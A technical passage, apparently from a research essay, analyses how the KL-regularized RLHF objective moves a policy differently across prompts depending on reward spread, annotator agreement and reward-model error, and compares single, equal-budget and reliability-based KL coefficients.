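At β = 1 this is 0.041 nats, close to the quadratic rule's 0.042. At β = 0.1 it is 1.3 nats against a predicted 4.2, and at β = 0.01 it is 3.6 against 417. For small β, the formula is close to log(1/β) − 1, so doubling the rewards adds only about 0.7 nats. The same doubling quadruples the divergence on a Gaussian prompt, and on a two-valued prompt near its ceiling it has almost no effect. (Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n reference responses, has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n on every prompt, whatever the scale of the rewards.)

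### Rare responses with high rewards

Two prompts can have the same reward spread and yet move the policy very different distances from the reference. For example, the reference policy might solve one problem with verifiable rewards 1% of the time and another 99% of the time. The spread of a 0-or-1 reward with success rate p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.0995 for both problems. The quadratic rule therefore predicts the same divergence for both, which is correct at large β. At β = 1 it predicts 0.005 nats, but the actual divergence is 0.010 for the hard problem and 0.003 for the easy one. At β = 0.1 it predicts 0.5 nats, but the actual values are 4.6 and 0.01, which differ by a factor of about 450. This happens because the policy has to change a great deal to solve the hard problem reliably but can improve very little on the easy one.

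A formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps to show why the standard deviation loses its importance. For any measurable property g of a response, the optimal policy changes the average of g by exactly

Cov_ref( g, exp(λr) ) / Z(x),

where Cov_ref is the covariance over the reference policy's responses. Setting g equal to the reward gives the reward gain. For small λ, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, and the formula reduces to λσ(x)². For large λ, exp(λr) is so much greater for the highest rewards than for the rest that a few responses can account for almost the entire covariance, even if the reference policy almost never produces them.

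If a prompt's rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding one response with a reward of 10 and a reference probability of one in a million raises the variance by only 0.0001. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives this response 1.3% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.61 nats, compared with 0.5 without it. At β = 0.5, the policy gives it 98.5% of the time, and the divergence is 13.6 nats instead of 2.

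An estimate of the reward spread would almost certainly miss this response, since even a sample of 8,192 responses would include it less than 1% of the time. If the reward model gave it a high score by mistake, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 puts almost all its probability on a wrongly scored response. Training might never find this response, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses it samples. The calculation describes the optimum, and a training run is less likely to reach an optimum that depends on rarer responses.

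### The square-root bound

There is also a limit on how much reward a policy can gain for a given divergence, and it applies to every policy, optimal or not. It requires the rewards to be sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. Precisely, if μ is the mean reward under the reference policy, there must be a number s such that

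log E_ref[ exp( t(r − μ) ) ] ≤ t²s²/2 for every t.

A Gaussian reward satisfies this with s equal to its standard deviation. Any bounded reward satisfies it with s equal to half its range, though a smaller value may also work. A valid s is never below the standard deviation.

Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that under this condition

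reward gain ≤ √(2 s² KL).

The proof is short. The KL-regularized objective for a prompt can never exceed β log Z(x), whatever the policy. Applying this with a coefficient of 1/t and subtracting μ from both sides gives

reward gain − KL/t ≤ (1/t) log E_ref[ exp( t(r − μ) ) ] ≤ ts²/2.

The gain is thus at most KL/t + ts²/2 for every positive t, and t = √(2 KL)/s minimizes this bound. Aouad and colleagues use essentially the same argument.

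Gaussian rewards attain the bound exactly. At β = 1, the narrow prompt gains 0.0612 against a limit of 0.0615, and the wide prompt gains 1.93 against a limit of 2.20. Mroueh concludes that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the limit, because the limit depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference policy. Heavier tails would allow a larger gain. Under the weaker "sub-gamma" condition, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

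The bound implies that raising a single prompt's mean reward by Δ requires a divergence of at least Δ²/(2s²) nats. It does not include β, so it cannot predict how far the policy will move. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) gives a related bound that does include β. With sub-Gaussian rewards, the optimal value of the regularized objective exceeds the reference policy's mean reward by at most s²/(2β), and Gaussian rewards again attain the bound. But this limits the gain net of the KL penalty, and a prompt can have a small net gain and a large divergence.

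The measured standard deviation also can't be used in place of s. On the problem with a 1% success rate, a policy that always succeeds gains 0.99 at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Using the standard deviation of 0.0995 would give a limit of 0.30, less than a third of the actual gain. The smallest valid s for this problem is about 0.33, which gives a limit just above 0.99. It is larger than the standard deviation because the rare successes add little to the standard deviation but a lot to the tail.

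Much of this literature averages the KL divergence over prompts. Mroueh bounds that average, as do Aouad and colleagues, who offer the bound as an explanation for Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 finding that reward at first rises with the square root of the divergence. A curve of average reward against average divergence cannot show how much each prompt contributed. At β = 1, the narrow and wide prompts have an average divergence of 0.32 nats and an average gain of 0.99, but the wide prompt accounts for 95% of the divergence and 97% of the gain.

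A spread measured over the pooled rewards of all prompts also includes differences between the prompts' average rewards, which are offsets and have no effect on the optimal policy. If the narrow and wide prompts had mean rewards of 0 and 10, the pooled standard deviation would be 5.2, although neither prompt has a spread above 2. The bound would still hold with a pooled s, but it would be much too loose.

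These formulas give the gain in the reward that training maximizes. Aouad and colleagues also bound the gain in the true reward when the policy can learn about it only from M comparisons. In their simplified model, true rewards are independent Gaussians and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain is then at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however large the divergence. Their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. With that M and p at its maximum of 1, the logarithm is 13.3, so divergence beyond about 13 nats would not raise the limit on true reward. A prompt with Gaussian rewards reaches that divergence when its reward spread is a little over five times β.

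### Measurements across prompts

No published study appears to report how the KL divergence is distributed over prompts after training with a single β. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts.

Their own experiment comes closest. They used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, then drew 4,000 samples from the trained model for each of 512 prompts. The average divergence was 6.76 nats. They also plotted separate estimates for a positive prompt, a neutral one and a negative one chosen to be adversarial, but three prompts are too few to test the quadratic rule. The purpose was to compare methods of estimating the divergence, and for the whole set of prompts they showed how the estimation error varied, not how the divergence did. They did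 not relate either one to the reward spread.

Aouad and colleagues calculated the divergence for each of 128 test prompts but reported only the average. For each prompt, they treated the 8,192 sampled responses as the complete set, weighted each response by the exponential of its reward model score, and computed the exact divergence of the resulting distribution. This method cannot give a divergence above log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which occurs when all the probability is on one sampled response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines where a trained model departs from its base model on competition mathematics problems, but it breaks the divergence down by position in the response instead of by prompt.

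Data like those of Aouad and colleagues would be enough to check the formulas against real reward distributions. On a logarithmic plot of divergence against reward spread, the points should follow the quadratic rule's line, which has slope 2, at large β. They should fall increasingly below that line as prompts approach their ceilings, except where rare responses have very high rewards. Trained networks may not behave the same way, since they share parameters between prompts and may stop well short of the optimum.

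## What determines the spread of a learned reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in learned reward between two responses is the log-odds that annotators prefer one to the other. A 62% preference gives a reward gap of about 0.5, as on the narrow prompt, and a 98.2% preference gives a gap of 4, as on the wide prompt. The KL penalty therefore has the least effect where annotators agree most. Annotators may agree because one response is much better or because the difference is easy to see, and we cannot tell which from comparisons alone. The spread also depends on how developers train the reward model and on which responses the reference policy produces.

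### Reward gaps as agreement rates

If a fraction p of annotators prefer the better of two responses, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one by exp(gap/β), which equals

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, the optimal probability of the better one is:

| Agreement | Reward gap | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
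|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 62% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 98.2% | 4.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

At β = 1, the policy gives the better response exactly as often as annotators prefer it. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference, and a larger β understates it.

Log-odds grow quickly near unanimity. An increase in agreement from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward gap, and so does an increase from 98% to 98.7%, even though the first requires one annotator in ten to switch preference and the second only about one in 150. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out this property of the RLHF objective and suggests that it may be undesirable.

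To get from single gaps to the spread of a whole prompt, we can use an identity from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The reward variance, σ(x)², equals half the average squared gap between two responses, y and y′, sampled independently from the reference policy:

σ(x)² = ½ E[ (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))² ].

If a prompt's rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, the Bradley–Terry model implies that, for half of all response pairs, annotators prefer the higher-reward response at least 56% of the time. This threshold rises to 72% for a standard deviation of 1 and 87% for a standard deviation of 2.

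### Preference strength and annotator noise

Researchers who study how people choose between products or travel routes have a standard model of imperfect choices. Each option has a utility, the person perceives that utility plus a random error, and the person picks the option that seems best. Let u be the utility gap between two responses to prompt x, and let s(x) be the scale of the errors on that prompt. If the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail, annotators prefer the better response with probability

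P = 1/(1 + e^(−u/s(x))).

With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the gap u/s(x). Doubling both u and s(x) doesn't change any preference rate, so the comparisons determine only the ratio.

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain the same problem for choice data in general. Their scale parameter, which is larger when the errors are smaller, multiplies the coefficients that describe people's tastes, and the data identify only the product. Researchers often set the scale to 1, which Hess and Rose describe as another way of saying that only the product can be estimated. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, adds that the scale still exists even though the data do not identify it, which matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

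Noise in the judgments matters for RLHF because it scales the reward on each prompt by 1/s(x). The effective KL coefficient, measured in units of utility, is then β(x) = β s(x), so the penalty holds the policy more strongly to the reference on prompts with noisier judgments.

Suppose two prompts ask medical questions, and the worse of two answers to each recommends a harmful dose. The stakes are equal, with a utility gap of 2 on both prompts. On the first, the wrong dose is in the opening sentence and s(x) is 0.5, so the learned gap is 4, the same as on the wide prompt. On the second, the wrong dose is in the middle of a long table and s(x) is 4, so the learned gap is 0.5, the same as on the narrow prompt. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 1.8% of the time on the first prompt and 38% on the second.

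We would get the same comparisons if the errors were equally easy to see, with s(x) = 1 on both prompts, but the second dose were only slightly worse than the correct one. More annotators would give more precise estimates of the two agreement rates but would not show which explanation is right. Comparing more responses to each prompt would not distinguish the explanations either, because s(x) divides every gap on a prompt by the same amount.

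If s(x) were the same on every prompt, it would change only the global scale of the rewards. The standard loss assumes this uniformity, because it makes the log-odds of a preference proportional to the reward gap, with one factor for all pairs. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes this and learns a separate factor for each pair instead. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses such a factor to represent the annotators' ability, with zero for random labels and infinity for perfect ones. This ability presumably varies with the prompt, since a person who can spot a rude reply may be unable to spot a flawed proof.

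More flexible statistical models don't solve the problem. Hess and Rose argue that studies claiming to separate random variation in scale from random variation in taste had merely fitted more flexible distributions. Separating the two should be possible with an additional measurement that also depends on the scale. For preference data, this might be the time an annotator takes or a separate rating of how much the two responses differ. Another approach, which Swait and Louviere used in 1993, makes the scale a function of something observable about the person or the choice, but Hess and Rose warn that unexplained differences in taste can then appear as differences in scale.

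Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of the disagreements by hand and found that differences over the right level of detail contributed to 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%.

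If half the annotators strongly prefer a short answer and half strongly prefer a long one, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two is zero. The gap would also be zero if nobody cared about length or could tell which answer was better. In all three cases the reward gives no reason to shift the policy from the reference, although in the first, shifting toward either length would satisfy half the users much better.

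### Unanimous preferences

When every annotator prefers the same response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry model can match the 100% preference rate only in the limit of an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy then never gives the losing response, however large β is, because the ratio exp(gap/β) is infinite at every positive β. If a prompt has two equally likely responses under the reference policy, dropping one adds only log 2 nats of KL divergence. The resulting penalty of 0.693β in reward is too small at any finite β to offset an infinite gap.

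Small samples of annotators are often unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators all agree 52% of the time and five all agree 33% of the time. A sample of one is always unanimous, and it favors the less popular response one time in five. In those cases, a reward model free to fit each pair separately would give an infinite reward gap in the wrong direction.

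Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that open preference datasets usually contain each pair only once. They calculate that estimating a pair's preference rate to within 10 percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels for true rates between 30% and 70%. The number depends on the true rate and on whether the desired confidence is 75%, 85% or 95%. They consider this workload unacceptable.

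DPO is more exposed to this problem because it has no separate reward model to limit the gaps. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implicit rewards overfit and tend toward infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability. This can happen because the DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, which can grow while both probabilities fall. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an objective that replaces the log-odds with a bounded quantity.

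### What keeps the gaps finite

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models underfit such labels in practice, and that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the RLHF policy close to the reference. They mention regularization (any technique that discourages extreme fits) and early stopping.

A simplified calculation shows why early stopping works. Let a single gap, g, be a free parameter that starts at zero, and give it one label. The loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), and gradient descent raises g at the rate 1/(1 + e^g), which shrinks rapidly as g grows. If t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the steps are small, then

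g + e^g = t + 1.

The gap is 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. It never stops growing, but each tenfold increase in training adds only about 2.3. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how long training lasted.

Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero during training, gives the gap a finite limit. We can imitate it by adding a penalty of (c/2)g² to the loss. With n labels that all favor the same response, the minimum satisfies

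n/(1 + e^g) = c g.

For c = 0.01, the gap is 3.4 with one label and 5.2 with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real weight decay acts on the weights instead of directly on the gap. But they show that with regularization, the learned gap depends on the number of comparisons as well as the agreement rate. Two prompts with unanimous labels can therefore have different spreads if one appears more often in the data.

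A network also has to generalize across prompts, which may limit the gaps more than either setting. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of pairs in which one response answers the question and the other evades it. Each pair has one label, and 80% of the labels favor the direct answer. A network that treats these pairs alike minimizes its loss with a gap of log 4, or 1.39, even though no individual pair has conflicting labels. The learned gap then reflects how often the labels agree across similar pairs. If the network memorizes individual pairs, this agreement no longer limits the gap. Similarly, noise on a particular prompt reduces the spread only if the network can distinguish that kind of prompt from others.

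Reward models trained on numerical ratings avoid the problem of infinite gaps because they minimize the squared difference between the reward and the annotators' rating, which is finite. But their unit is a rating point, so a gap of 1 does not imply a preference rate of 73%. Of the six main reward models compared in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), three were trained on preferences and three on ratings. Training settings also vary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained both sizes of their own rating-based model for two passes through the data, but used a weight decay of 0.1 for the larger and none for the smaller.

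### Fitted gaps and actual agreement

Lin and colleagues found some evidence that trained reward models assign larger reward gaps to pairs on which preference judgments agree more. They took 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and asked GPT-4 to judge each pair 12 times. They then sorted the pairs into five equal groups by reward gap. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on over half the pairs in the largest-gap group, but on fewer than 40% in the smallest-gap group. However, the pairs came from the reward model's training set, so some of the large gaps may reflect labels it had fitted.

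Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on held-out pairs and compared the results with human judgments. For each dataset they trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority's choice and another on every annotator's label, and tested both on 500 pairs. They also tested a public 27-billion-parameter model, Skywork, on MultiPref. The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the response it favored:

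| Reward model | Test data | No annotator opposed the majority's choice | Most annotators reported a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority choices | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on all labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority choices | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The gaps are smaller on ties, as they should be, but they are not zero. For the MultiPref model trained on majority choices, the probability of 0.79 on pairs with a clear winner corresponds to a gap of about 1.3, and the probability of 0.66 on ties corresponds to a gap of about 0.7, about half as large. Training on every label instead of the majority choice reduces the gap on clear pairs from about 1.3 to 0.7, which at the same β would cut the divergence predicted by the quadratic rule to less than a third.

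Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models' gaps between the two responses were similar whether annotators agreed or disagreed about the winner. Majority voting could explain this for some of the models, since it records a three-to-one vote the same way as a four-to-zero vote, but the models trained on every label showed the same pattern.

These results can be consistent with those of Lin and colleagues. Asking GPT-4 the same question 12 times measures how consistent one judge is, whereas people on a panel also differ in what they want. GPT-4 might pick the same answer every time when comparing a long one with a short one, even if the panel is divided. The reward gap may depend more on how visible a difference is than on how many people favor one side. If so, the KL penalty is weak both where annotators agree and on many prompts where they are divided over an obvious difference.

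### The reference policy, length and automatic checks

The reward spread σ(x) also depends on the reference policy. Razin and colleagues stress that the same reward model can produce a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. On the wide prompt, the spread is 2 when the reference policy gives each response half the time. If it gives one of them 99% of the time, the spread falls to 0.4, although the reward gap is still 4 and annotators agree as much as before. A request for a country's capital will usually have a small spread because nearly all the sampled answers are the same. Requests for poems produce more varied responses, which increases the spread, but differences in taste can reduce annotators' agreement, which decreases it.

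Features that have little to do with quality can also add to the spread, the best-known example being length. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that annotators tend to favor longer responses, even though individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Suppose a reward is the sum of two independent Gaussian parts, one for quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one for length with a standard deviation of 1.2. The total standard deviation is 1.3, and the KL divergence from the reference is 6.8 times what it would be from quality alone. The expected gain in quality is still 0.25/β, the same as without the length term, because all of the policy's additional movement changes length.

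Chance in reward-model training also affects the spread. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with the same settings, the resulting models ranked 15% to 19% of same-prompt response pairs differently. Some of the differences in reward on a prompt are therefore specific to one training run.

Verifiable rewards have no annotators and no Bradley–Terry scale. The gap between a correct and an incorrect response is 1 on every problem, so the spread depends only on how often the reference policy passes. For a pass rate of p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when the policy passes half the time, falls to 0.3 at pass rates of 10% and 90%, and is zero when the policy always passes or always fails. The spread of a learned reward can also vary with the size of the gaps between responses, and it has no such maximum. The wide prompt's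 spread of 2 is four times the largest possible spread of a verifiable reward, so at the same large β its divergence would be about 16 times that of a verifiable reward with the largest spread.

### Measured variation within prompts

Reward models differ widely in scale. On the MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, Zhang and colleagues measured an average reward gap of 7.33 for Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on both preferences and ratings. Skywork's average probability of 0.84 on the same pairs corresponds to a gap of about 1.7. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so Razin and colleagues normalized their reward models before comparing variances.

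Modrzejewski and Radzikowski avoided the problem of units by measuring the fraction of a reward model's variance that lies between prompts. The rest is variation among responses to the same prompt. They scored existing responses from the validation sets of HelpSteer2 and the earlier HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, between 34% and 64% of the variance lay between prompts for their six main reward models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer, with 378 prompts and four responses per prompt, the range was 45% to 65% across all 18 released models they tested, including language models acting as judges.

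If developers normalize a reward model to a pooled standard deviation of 1, the HelpSteer2 figures imply an average variance within prompts of 0.36 to 0.66, and offsets account for the rest. The square root of that average gives a typical spread within prompts of only 0.6 to 0.8. Because the average variance differs, two reward models with the same pooled scale can differ by a factor of 1.8 in the average divergence that the quadratic rule predicts at the same β.

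These measurements do not show how much the spread varies across prompts. They also use responses already in the datasets, whereas σ(x) depends on the responses of the specific reference policy used in training. Estimating σ(x) for individual prompts would take many more samples, because with four responses and Gaussian rewards, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 40%.

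## Whether every prompt should have the same KL coefficient

A prompt's reward spread can reflect how strong people's preferences are, how consistently annotators express them, or how large the reward model's errors are. A single β treats all three alike. Developers could keep a single β, give every prompt the same KL budget, or penalize divergence more heavily where the reward is unreliable. Each choice is optimal if its assumptions about the spread hold, but developers cannot tell from preference data alone which assumptions hold on a given prompt. The Gaussian comparisons, the reliability rule and the test cases below follow from the formulas already derived for Gaussian and two-valued rewards, and do not come from published work.

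### One coefficient for all prompts

The argument for a single β assumes that developers want the highest average reward within a budget of Δ nats of average divergence over all prompts. Mroueh states the alignment problem in this form. The solution tilts the reference policy by exp(r/β) on every prompt, with one β chosen so that the average divergence equals Δ. This β is the budget's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which average reward would rise if the budget grew.

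The multiplier has to be the same on every prompt to maximize average reward within the divergence budget. As λ = 1/β rises, a prompt's expected reward grows at the rate Var_λ(r) and its divergence at the rate λ Var_λ(r). The marginal gain in expected reward is therefore 1/λ = β per nat of divergence, whatever the reward distribution. If β differed between two prompts, moving some divergence from the prompt with the lower β to the one with the higher β would raise the average reward.

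Take two equally common prompts with Gaussian rewards, one with a spread of 0.5 and the other with a spread of 2, and an average budget of 1 nat. A coefficient of 1.03 uses exactly this budget:

| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence with one β | 0.12 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Reward gain with one β | 0.24 | 3.88 | 2.06 |
| Divergence with equal budgets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward gain with equal budgets | 0.71 | 2.83 | 1.77 |

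Giving each prompt 1 nat reduces the average gain by about 14%. With Gaussian rewards, the fraction of the gain that remains under equal budgets is always the mean spread divided by the root-mean-square spread. The reduction is zero if all the spreads are equal, and it grows as they vary more.

This argument assumes that a nat of divergence does the same harm on every prompt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) describes the KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the original model's general capability remains after training. A nat of divergence in the wording of a poem may well do less damage than a nat in the answer to a legal question.

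The argument also assumes that a reward difference of 1 matters equally on every prompt, which is harder to defend. A learned reward gap measures agreement among annotators, who can all prefer the same response even when the difference between the responses is unimportant.

One reply is that log-odds have a natural unit. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call a policy "preference matching" if its probabilities are proportional to exp(r), so that it gives each response as often as people would choose it. They look for a regularizer that produces this policy and depends only on a response's probability. The only one, apart from terms that don't affect the solution, is entropy with a coefficient of exactly 1. This coefficient needs no tuning and is the same for every prompt, however widely the prompt's rewards are spread.

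Standard RLHF with β = 1 matches preferences only if the reference policy is uniform. If annotators prefer one of two responses 60% of the time and the reference policy produces that response 80% of the time, the optimal policy produces it 86% of the time. But developers cannot simply drop the reference policy. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the entropy term alone, its text stopped reading like natural language. They had to restrict the entropy term to responses to which the reference policy assigns reasonably high probability.

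The natural unit also doesn't settle whether every prompt should have the same KL coefficient, because it converts rewards into choice frequencies without measuring how much each choice matters. Xiao and colleagues require the policy to match annotators' choice frequencies only on prompts with no single correct answer. If 90% of annotators recognize the correct answer to a factual question with two candidate answers, a preference-matching policy gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

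### The same KL budget for every prompt

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) sets a KL limit for each prompt, with β as the multiplier of that limit. If the limit is the same number ε on every prompt, the multipliers generally have to differ. For Gaussian rewards, setting σ(x)²/(2β(x)²) equal to ε gives

β(x) = σ(x)/√(2ε).

The policy is then proportional to π_ref exp( √(2ε) r/σ(x) ), which is the same as dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ(x) and using a KL coefficient of 1/√(2ε) for every prompt. The average reward rises by √(2ε) standard deviations on every prompt. For ε = 1, it rises by 1.41 standard deviations, which makes it higher than the rewards of 92% of the reference policy's responses.

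Multiplying a prompt's rewards by any positive number leaves this policy unchanged, because the spread changes by the same factor. This is its main attraction for anyone who thinks learned reward units are not comparable across prompts. Suppose the spreads of 0.5 and 2 reflect only units, and one standard deviation is worth the same on both prompts. A single β then gains an average of 1.21 standard deviations, while equal budgets gain 1.41. Wrongly using a single β therefore loses 14% of the gain, the same percentage as wrongly using equal budgets, so this calculation is no reason to prefer a single β by default.

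Equal KL budgets also limit the damage from reward errors when developers don't know where the errors are. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the average reward error under the trained policy by the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data, multiplied by a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from the responses in those data. If the data came from the reference policy and the rewards are Gaussian, the coefficient for a single prompt is e^KL. Equal budgets make it 2.7 on both prompts, whereas a single β makes it 1.1 on the prompt with the narrower reward spread and 6.6 on the other.

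But equal budgets also discard real differences in importance. On a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, a gap of one standard deviation corresponds to a preference rate of 50.25%, yet the policy still moves a full nat to increase reward. Developers could set larger budgets for important prompts and smaller ones for trivial prompts. Importance would then be an explicit choice rather than an accident of reward-model training, but developers would have to judge it using information other than the comparisons.

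Dividing by the spread gives every prompt exactly the same KL budget only when rewards are Gaussian. On the earlier problem with a 1% success rate, ε = 1 sets β(x) to 0.07, which brings the policy's KL divergence close to its maximum of 4.6 nats. Limiting the KL to 1 nat would require a coefficient of about 0.25 and would raise the success rate to only 36%. On the problem with a 99% success rate, no coefficient can bring the KL up to 1 nat, because its maximum is only 0.01 nats.

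### A coefficient based on reliability

A third position is that the coefficient should depend on how much developers can trust the reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, and the two are independent and Gaussian over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Let ρ(x) be the share of the learned reward's variance that comes from the true reward. Training on the learned reward with tilt λ gives a divergence of λ²σ(x)²/2, as before.

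The covariance formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which Paes and colleagues also prove, gives the gain in true reward. With Gaussian variables, the gain is λ times the covariance of the true and learned rewards. The error is independent of the true reward, so that covariance is just the variance of the true reward, ρ(x)σ(x)². The true reward minus the KL penalty therefore improves on the reference policy by

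λ ρ(x)σ(x)² − β λ²σ(x)²/2.

This is largest at λ = ρ(x)/β, which means that the prompt should have the coefficient

β(x) = β/ρ(x).

The rule is a form of regression to the mean. If only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from differences in true reward, then our best estimate of the true reward of a response that scores 5 above average is 1 above average.

Consider two prompts on which the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward has no error on the first. On the second, its error has a standard deviation of 2, so the learned reward has a variance of 5 and ρ = 0.2.

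| | Divergence | Gain in true reward | Gain minus penalty at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error, coefficient 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error, coefficient 1 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Error, coefficient 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Like the length bias described earlier, the error moves the policy further from the reference policy, here five times as far, without changing the true gain. The prompt needed a stronger penalty but got a weaker one. Whenever less than half the reward variance is real, a policy trained on the raw reward scores lower than the reference policy on true reward minus the KL penalty.

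A wide spread does not always call for a higher coefficient. If the error is the same size on every prompt, it makes up a larger share of a narrow spread than of a wide one. With an error of 0.4, ρ is 0.36 on a prompt with a spread of 0.5 and 0.96 on a prompt with a spread of 2, so the rule gives coefficients of 2.8β and 1.04β. Equal budgets would instead give the prompt with the narrower spread a quarter of the other's coefficient. Annotator noise differs from this kind of error because it shrinks the learned reward, which already strengthens the penalty.

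A result from Khalaf and colleagues gives some support for using different KL coefficients for different prompts. They show that, under certain conditions, as optimization against an imperfect reward gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The reversal point depends on how the imperfect reward relates to the true one, so if that relationship varies between prompts, the best amount of optimization does too.

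The practical difficulty is measuring ρ(x). Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a standard reward model gives one score and no indication of its uncertainty. Developers can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of error, but with five models the estimated variance is typically off by 71%, and errors that all the models share don't show up as disagreement. To check whether uncertainty estimates are informative, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) measures how accurate each method's predictions are on the half of the test samples that method marks as most certain.

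Averaging reward models can help even without an estimate of ρ(x). If the models' errors in the example were independent, averaging four models would cut the error variance from 4 to 1 and raise ρ from 0.2 to 0.5. Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the gap between the trained policy's reward and the ideal shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models averaged.

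A different objection is that the reward's reliability can vary between responses to the same prompt, which a per-prompt coefficient ignores. Hahami and colleagues correct each response's reward separately. If the uncertainty about a response's reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, they replace the reward with μ − v/(2β), a cautious value that assumes an adversary can shift the reward, subject to a penalty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) similarly penalizes changes to the policy more on prompt–response pairs with more uncertain rewards, and shows that the resulting policy is less likely to do worse than the reference policy.

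But this correction cannot replace the per-prompt coefficient. If v is the same for every response to a prompt, v/(2β) is a constant offset and does not affect the optimal policy. The correction penalizes responses whose rewards are more uncertain than those of the alternatives, while the reliability rule accounts for uncertainty that is equal across responses. A complete treatment would need both, unless μ already properly shrinks unreliable scores toward the prompt's average.

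### What the coefficient should depend on

We can derive all three positions from one formula. Let τ(x) be the spread of the true reward on a prompt, and let κ(x) be its correlation with the learned reward. If the two rewards are jointly Gaussian and the correlation is positive, the same maximization gives

β(x) = β σ(x) / ( κ(x) τ(x) ),

where β is the price of a nat in units of true reward. The policy's divergence on the prompt is then κ(x)²τ(x)²/(2β²).

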